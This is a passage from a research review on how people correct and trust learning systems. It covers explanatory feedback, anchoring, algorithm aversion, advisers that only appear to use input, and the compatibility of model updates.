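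Teso and Kersting tested the copies on 70,000 pictures of clothing, each with a small grey patch added to a corner. The patch's shade depended on the type of clothing in the training pictures and was random in the test pictures. A neural network trained on the labels scored 97.8% on the training pictures but 48.2% on the test pictures, because it had learned to rely on the patch's shade. Adding one copy of each training picture with a randomly shaded patch raised the test score to 82.1%, and adding five raised it to 85.8%.

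These figures show what perfect corrections could achieve. The researchers used a program to generate the corrections for every training picture, and no user would mark tens of thousands of patches by hand.

In another simulation, two rules fitted every label equally well. One rule made an image positive if its four corners had the same colour, and the other if the three middle pixels of its top row had three different colours. Adding more labels therefore could not show which rule the user meant. Corrected explanations steered one kind of classifier towards whichever rule the researchers chose. They had little effect on another kind, which tends to spread its weight over many inputs, so correcting a model's reasons helps only if the model can adopt the correction.

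### Trust, effort and anchoring

To study trust, Teso and Kersting had 17 students watch a simulated system learn to classify small black-and-white images. The students saw three sessions, which had the same images and predictions and differed only in the explanations. In each session, the first three predictions were wrong and the last two were right. The table shows how many of the 17 students answered yes to each question.

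| Question | No explanations | Explanations that became correct | Explanations that stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the system learn to classify correctly? | 11 | 13 | 5 |
| Did it learn the right rule? | 6 | 11 | 2 |
| Would you like to check ten more images? | 14 | 12 | 7 |

Bad reasons lowered confidence in the system's answers much more than good reasons raised it. A rise from 11 to 13 is only two students, which is weak support for the paper's claim that explanatory feedback can boost trust. The students also watched someone else supply the labels instead of giving feedback themselves, and nobody corrected an explanation.

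Ghai and colleagues had 36 people train models by judging whether people in a census earned more than $80,000 a year. A third of the participants only gave labels, a third also saw the model's prediction, and a third saw both the prediction and an explanation, which was a bar chart of the five details that counted most. Each participant gave 20 answers to each of two models, an early one that had started from two examples and a late one that had already learned from 200 more.

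Among people who saw explanations, trust was 2.42 out of 5 for the early model and 2.99 for the late one. Among those who only gave labels, it was about 3 for both, and the difference between the two patterns was significant (p = 0.03). The early models were right about 65% of the time after training and the late ones about 80%, so the explanations helped people tell them apart. The explanations lowered trust in the less accurate model, while trust in the more accurate one was about the same with or without them.

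People who saw explanations rated their mental workload at 3.00 for the early model and 3.14 for the late one, compared with 2.08 and 2.25 for those who only gave labels. The increase was significant only among people who knew something about AI. Ghai and colleagues suggest that these people examined the explanations more carefully.

The anchoring effect depended on how well people knew the task, which the researchers measured with 20 practice questions. People who had done well in practice gave more accurate labels when they saw the model's explanation than when they saw only its prediction. People who had done badly gave less accurate labels with the explanation, and they were more often wrong when they agreed with the model. Each condition had 12 people, so these comparisons are between groups of about six. The models improved by similar amounts in all three conditions.

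In 81 of the 142 usable comments on the explanations, people wanted a detail to count more or less, as in "Too much weight put into being married". They typically mentioned one detail at a time and rarely said how large the change should be. With EluciDebug's bars, they would have had to choose an amount, which they may not have had in mind. The models in this study learned only from the labels, so the comments had no effect on them. The study therefore can't show whether correcting a model's reasons makes people trust it more.

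### When sensible corrections make the model worse

People can also be wrong about what a model should use. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, asked 25 people with some training in machine learning to improve a classifier that had learned from 400 film reviews to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Participants saw 56 words one at a time and decided whether the classifier should keep using each one. The screen showed ten examples of the word in reviews, along with the classifier's F1 with and without the word on 100 other reviews.

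On those 100 reviews, average F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807. On 2,500 reviews that nobody had used to make the decisions, it fell from 0.774 to 0.763. That fall could be due to chance (p = 0.23), but the improvement participants saw on their screens did not carry over to these other reviews. Participants had checked every change against the same 100 reviews, so some words looked useless only because of a few unusual reviews.

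However, participants gave roughly three times as much weight to how positive or negative a word sounded as to its effect on F1. A neutral word such as "prior" can still help a classifier if it happens to be more common in one kind of review, even though it seems irrelevant next to a word like "awful".

Wu and colleagues then ran 97,200 simulations of such choices on film reviews, tweets and emails, with several kinds of classifier. On average, the changes made the classifiers slightly better with 500 labelled examples and slightly worse with 5,000. This fits the EluciDebug results, where changing words helped a classifier that started with ten emails, but labelling helped more once people had supplied enough labels. A user's knowledge of which words matter is most useful when the model has too little data to learn this itself.

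Another difference between the two studies is that Wu and colleagues' participants could only remove words and weren't shown how the classifier used them, while EluciDebug's users could add words and see their probabilities. Wu and colleagues nevertheless criticise EluciDebug for not setting aside separate examples to check progress.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments support the older findings on anchoring, but the benefits of correcting a model's reasons have been harder to reproduce with language models.

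The photo experiments by Pesenti and colleagues tested how accurately people correct a model's reasons. Participants believed that each box marked the part of a photo that had led the model to detect a face, so moving the box corrected the model's reason. In the first experiment, their final boxes covered 88% of the face on average in easy photos but 62% in difficult ones. CAIPI's simulations, by contrast, assumed that every correction was right. Because the model in the photo experiments was fictitious, the experiments don't show how much damage inaccurate corrections would do.

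In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had 80 people check a language model's solutions to four maths problems, two of which were wrong. When participants noticed a mistake, they wrote a correction at that step, and the model kept the earlier steps and regenerated the rest. One group saw ordinary reasoning, while the other saw separate steps, each with its goal, assumptions and result. The second group could also click a step to see which earlier steps it depended on.

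| | Separate steps | Ordinary reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use, out of 7 | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness, out of 7 | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust, out of 7 | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| First answers judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| People who caught at least one wrong answer | 13 of 37 | 24 of 43 |
| Wrong answers repaired, among people who caught one | 36% | 60% |

Only ease of use and usefulness differed significantly, and the test for usefulness was one-sided. People found the separate steps easier to use but were no better at finding or repairing mistakes with them, and may have been worse. Schröppel suggests length was the problem, since the structured solutions were about three times as long. Both groups could correct the model, so the study doesn't show how correcting it affected trust. But average trust was above 6 out of 7 even though the system's first answers were wrong half the time, which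 suggests many participants trusted it too much.

Some people don't want to inspect a model's reasoning. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) describes Hippo, a tool that displays a language model's reasoning as a tree that users can edit. In interviews for the paper, one participant had always wanted to edit a model's reasoning, while others saw no need to look at the steps. Another had read much of the reasoning but thought doing so every time might be impractical.

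Users who accept an answer are also less likely to notice faults in the reasoning behind it. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), agreement with a language model's answer was the strongest influence on trust, even when the reasoning was flawed, and those who agreed more with the answer detected fewer errors. This is a problem for CAIPI's most distinctive step, which depends on users noticing a bad reason behind an answer they accept.

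The evidence on people who know little about the task is mixed. Ghai and colleagues found that explanations misled them. But in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who couldn't solve a problem themselves judged a model's answers better with an explanation than with the solution alone. They did about equally well with a summary of the model's reasoning as with arguments for and against its answer, but they accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides. Explanations that include reasons to doubt the answer may therefore help users notice what needs correcting.

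## Control over outputs and visible response to feedback

People may use a system more when they can change its outputs, even if the system doesn't learn from the changes. The main evidence comes from research on algorithm aversion, people's tendency to avoid a forecasting model once they know it makes mistakes, even when it forecasts better than they do.

### Adjusting a model's forecasts

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to forecast the percentile ranks of 20 high school students on a maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and knew that a statistical model using the same facts was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Before forecasting, most participants chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own. The researchers varied how much people who chose the model could change its forecasts.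 A second experiment, with 816 online workers, allowed smaller changes. The table shows the share who chose the model.

| What people could change | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Ten of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% | Not tested |
| Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Every forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | Not tested | 71% |
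| Every forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | Not tested | 68% |

The last row is the most surprising, because an adjustment of two percentiles helps so little. Moving every forecast two percentiles in the right direction would reduce the model's average error from 17.5 to 15.5 at best. The bonus in that experiment dropped by 10 cents for every five percentiles of error, and it would be 20 cents at either average. People with this option changed the forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average. They seem to have wanted some say in the result more than a better forecast.

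In both experiments, people who could adjust the model made smaller errors and earned more than people who couldn't. They did better because more of them used the model, whose forecasts were better than their own, though their adjustments often made its forecasts worse.

A third experiment tested whether people would stay with the model after seeing how it had performed. The researchers assigned 818 online workers a method for ten forecasts, told them their average error, and let them choose a method for ten more. Those who had been able to adjust the model in the first round were more likely to choose to use it without adjustments (30%, compared with 12% of those who had not), and they rated its accuracy more highly relative to their own. However, people who couldn't adjust the model had made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they hadn't seen how large their errors would be.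 Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to the difference.

Limits on the adjustments improved accuracy. In the second round, people who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles had an average error of 17.90, compared with 20.25 for those who could change it freely. People had partly selected themselves into these groups, but the researchers had randomly assigned which of the two options each person was offered, and those offered the limited one did better overall.

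All these adjustments are overrides, so the experiments show that people value control over outputs but can't show whether they value teaching a system. The effect also occurs with human forecasts. In a further experiment, being able to adjust forecasts by up to five percentiles raised the share of participants who chose a model's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's from 21% to 41%.

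Dietvorst and colleagues let people change the model's outputs but didn't require it, and mainly measured whether they chose to use the model. In the 2020 face-detection experiment, where people who repaired a detector's outputs trusted it less, participants had to repair every error they found and didn't decide whether to use the detector. These differences may explain the seemingly conflicting results, since someone might welcome the right to change an output and still resent having to fix 18 of them.

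### Replications and their limits

Other teams have found the same effect with different tasks. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) had 280 people predict hourly bike rentals, which averaged 190, with a model that was off by about 80. The share of people who chose the model was 51.1% when they had to use its predictions unchanged and 73.9% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bikes.

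Half of the participants also saw charts of how the model used the weather, the time and other inputs. Among participants who had to choose, 63.9% of those who saw the charts chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The charts were a global explanation that people saw once, before they began, so the result is weak evidence about local explanations shown beside each output. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 people to detect an effect on accuracy as small as the one in their data.

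Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, tested a form of influence closer to feature-level feedback. They asked 157 students to forecast a share price over ten periods and offered them a forecasting program. Some could adjust each of the program's forecasts by up to €5, about 5% of the average price. Others could choose once, from four levels, how strongly the program would weigh investors' mood.

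| Influence on the program | Chose the program | Average error of those who chose it | Average error of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | €13.40 | €16.18 |
| Adjust each forecast | 69% | €13.52 | €15.14 |
| Set the weight of one input | 58% | €13.30 | €15.15 |

The third column shows that the adjustments increased the program's error by about 12 cents. People who relied on their own forecasts were off by €18.28 on average, so switching to the program reduced a person's error by almost €5. This improvement outweighed the small loss from the adjustments, so the group as a whole did better.

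Only the chance to adjust forecasts had a significant effect on people's choices. The data don't establish Gubaydullina and colleagues' conclusion that people want the final say over results and that influence over the program's design is not enough. The gap between 69% and 58% could be due to chance (p is about 0.25), and a larger experiment might find that setting an input helps too. Participants also knew that the input they could set was the weakest of the four the program used.

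Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a paper also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, compared control over the model with control over its outputs, using workers from two online platforms. Letting people choose the algorithm that would train the model reduced their aversion to it, but letting them change the model's input factors did not. Combining the two kinds of control worked no better than either alone. Their replication of the original effect succeeded only in part, and they warn of problems in reproducing it.

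Control can increase people's use of an algorithm without improving their decisions. In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 people chose between a recommendation from an algorithm and an equally accurate one from another participant. Being able to monitor and adjust recommendations raised the share who chose the algorithm by 7 percentage points but lowered accuracy. People were less likely to adjust the least accurate recommendations. The results probably differ from those of the earlier experiments because people had a different alternative to the algorithm. When people give up their own poor forecasts for a better model, the gain can outweigh the harm from their adjustments. In this experiment, the alternative was as accurate as the algorithm, so switching to the algorithm brought no gain.

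### An adviser that only appeared to use people's input

Whether people respond to believing that a system uses their input is a separate question from whether they can change its output. Gomez, Unberath and Huang (2023), in *Mitigating knowledge imbalance in AI-advised decision-making through collaborative user involvement*, asked 28 people to identify uncommon birds in 24 photos with an AI adviser's help. The participants knew very little about birds, and had named fewer than one in five on average in a test beforehand.

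Each person saw eight photos in each of three conditions. In one, they clicked a button and the adviser named a bird. In another, they described at least three features, such as wing colour, before the adviser named the bird. In the third, the adviser also suggested which features to describe. After each description, the interface showed a two-second animation that imitated processing. The researchers had fixed all the names in advance, so the descriptions had no effect on the advice. Of the 24 names, 15 were right.

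| What the person did before the advice | Accepted the advice | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for it | 34% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Described the bird | 50% | 51% | 49% |
| Described features that the adviser suggested | 48% | 47% | 50% |

People accepted more advice after describing the bird, but they accepted wrong names about as often as right ones. They rated their sense of working as a team with the adviser at 2.36 out of 5 when they only asked for advice, 3.21 when they described the bird and 3.71 when the adviser guided them. Their ratings of trust didn't differ significantly.

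Gomez and colleagues attribute the higher acceptance to people helping to produce the advice. But describing a bird also makes a person look at it more closely, which may make a plausible name seem to fit. A comparison group that described each bird to the researchers, knowing the adviser would not see the description, would separate the two explanations.

Whatever the cause, the extra acceptance was not based on accuracy. A developer could get the same result with a feedback form that discards everything users type into it. It would work best on users who can't judge the answers, who are also the ones wrong advice would harm most.

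### When feedback seems to have no effect

A system can also learn from feedback without the user seeing any sign of it. Honeycutt and colleagues cite work by Stumpf and colleagues on how people give feedback to learning programs as evidence that users can become frustrated when they can't see how their feedback has changed a model. Users may also be unsure what to do next. Part of the difficulty is that they may expect large changes sooner than the model can produce them.

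For example, the larger email sorter needed 40 corrections for "season". A user would have seen the same mistake after each of the first 39, and couldn't have told from the screen whether the sorter was using their corrections or discarding them.

In research on human teams, people trusted a leader less for ignoring their input, which suggests that users' trust in a model could depend on whether it visibly responds to their feedback. Honeycutt and colleagues report that in one such study, by Korsgaard and colleagues (1995), team members were also more confident that a decision was right when the leader had considered their input. Van den Bos and colleagues found a similar pattern with decision procedures, which people also judged fairer when they could contribute.

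The comparison with software has limits, because a leader who ignores a colleague may be showing a lack of respect, while people may not take a mail program's repeated error as an insult. Experiments on correcting systems haven't settled whether the research on teams applies to software, since believing that a face detector would learn had no detectable effect on trust. A direct test would compare people whose corrections visibly change the next outputs, people whose corrections change the model too little to notice, and people who know that nobody will use their corrections. If the research on teams does apply, the second group should trust the system least.

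Expectations affect how people interpret a small change. *Human Expectations and Perceptions of Learning in Machine Teaching* (2023) studied people without machine learning expertise as they taught a model a common classification task. It examined how their expectations, their impressions of the model's learning and their engagement related to the outcome of the teaching. The paper cites research on expectation confirmation, which holds that satisfaction with a product depends on how its performance compares with what the person expected. By that account, the same small improvement could please a user who expected nothing and disappoint one who expected a lot.

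Evidence that a system can learn may help people tolerate its errors. *Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2021) compared how much people relied on human and algorithmic advisers. People relied equally on both when they didn't know them, but differently once they had seen them make mistakes. Showing people that an adviser could learn offset this effect. In the 2020 face-detection experiment, trust fell even when the system appeared to improve, perhaps because participants had to correct the errors themselves, while those in the 2021 study only took advice.

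### Updates that break familiar outputs

Visible change can also do harm. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues showed that an update can make a model more accurate and still make the people who use it perform worse. The update may introduce errors in cases where users had learned to rely on the model. To measure this, they defined compatibility as the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right:

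compatibility = (cases both models get right) / (cases the old model gets right)

Suppose an old email sorter labels 80 of 100 messages correctly. After retraining on users' corrections, the new version labels 90 correctly, but it mislabels 8 of the 80 that the old version got right.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 18 | 2 | 20 |
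| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The number of errors has halved from 20 to 10, but eight of the ten are in messages that the old version had labelled correctly. The new version therefore correctly labels 72 of the 80 messages that the old version got right, which gives a compatibility of 0.9.

The update's effect on a user depends on their habits. A user whose trust is well calibrated has learned exactly which kinds of message the old sorter gets wrong, so they check those 20 and accept the other 80 without reading them. Before the update, every message ends up in the right folder. If they keep the same habits afterwards, eight messages end up in the wrong folder and the combined accuracy of user and sorter drops from 100% to 92%. A user who trusts the sorter too much and accepts every label without checking benefits from the update, because their accuracy rises from 80% to 90%.

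A compatibility of 0.9 is what chance would produce here, though it may sound high. If the new version's errors were unrelated to the old version's, it would be right on 90% of any group of messages, including 72 of the 80 that the old version got right. With these two accuracies, compatibility can't fall below 0.875, because the new version makes only ten errors in total. It would be 1 if all ten were among the 20 messages that the old version got wrong. Two updates that both raise accuracy from 80% to 90% can therefore feel very different to the same user.

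Bansal and colleagues found that standard training didn't produce compatible updates on three tasks with high stakes. They proposed training the new model to minimise

L + λD

where L is the usual loss on all the training examples, D counts the loss only on examples that the old model got right, and λ sets how much those examples count. A larger λ protects more of the old answers but can make the new model less accurate overall.

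Feedback gives the developer a reason to update the model often, which makes unexpected new mistakes more likely. Hardly anyone in the first email experiment expected new mistakes. A user who spends an afternoon correcting labels and then finds errors in a folder that used to be reliable could reasonably conclude that their corrections had made the model worse.

### What a system can show after feedback

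These findings suggest that after a user corrects an output, the system should show what it recorded, when the correction will take effect, and what changed as a result. The table gives an example of each for the inbox, along with the closest evidence.

| What the user learns | Example | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What the system recorded | "Moved to hockey. The sorter will learn from this message." | Gomez and colleagues imitated processing of people's input, but never varied this separately |
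| When it takes effect | "The sorter updates tonight." | The email experiments told everyone that the model would learn after the last message |
| What changed | "Since the update, 12 other messages have moved to hockey." | Berger and colleagues demonstrated an adviser's ability to learn |

None of these experiments compared people who received such a message with people who didn't, so its effect on trust is untested. Honeycutt and colleagues cite evidence that people contribute more to social groups when they learn how others are using their contributions. Users who receive a message might therefore give more feedback, though they wouldn't necessarily trust the model more.

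Showing users a record of the correction would at least remove one source of confusion, because they could see whether they had made a correction or only an override. Someone who moves a message and reads "This message only" won't expect the sorter to handle the next one differently. Showing the time of the next update would stop people from counting errors made before then as proof that their corrections had no effect. If the update changes no labels, the interface could accurately report that the sorter's confidence in the old label has fallen, as happens after the first few corrections about "season".

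A developer can use users' confirmations to report what retraining made worse. A confirmation hardly alters the model, but it records an output that the user has seen and agreed with. After retraining, the developer can run the new version on the confirmed messages. If it keeps 47 of 50 confirmed labels, compatibility on these messages is 0.94, and the program can ask the user to check the other three before it moves anything. The developer has to keep some confirmed messages out of the training set for this purpose, because testing only on training examples would miss many of the new errors.
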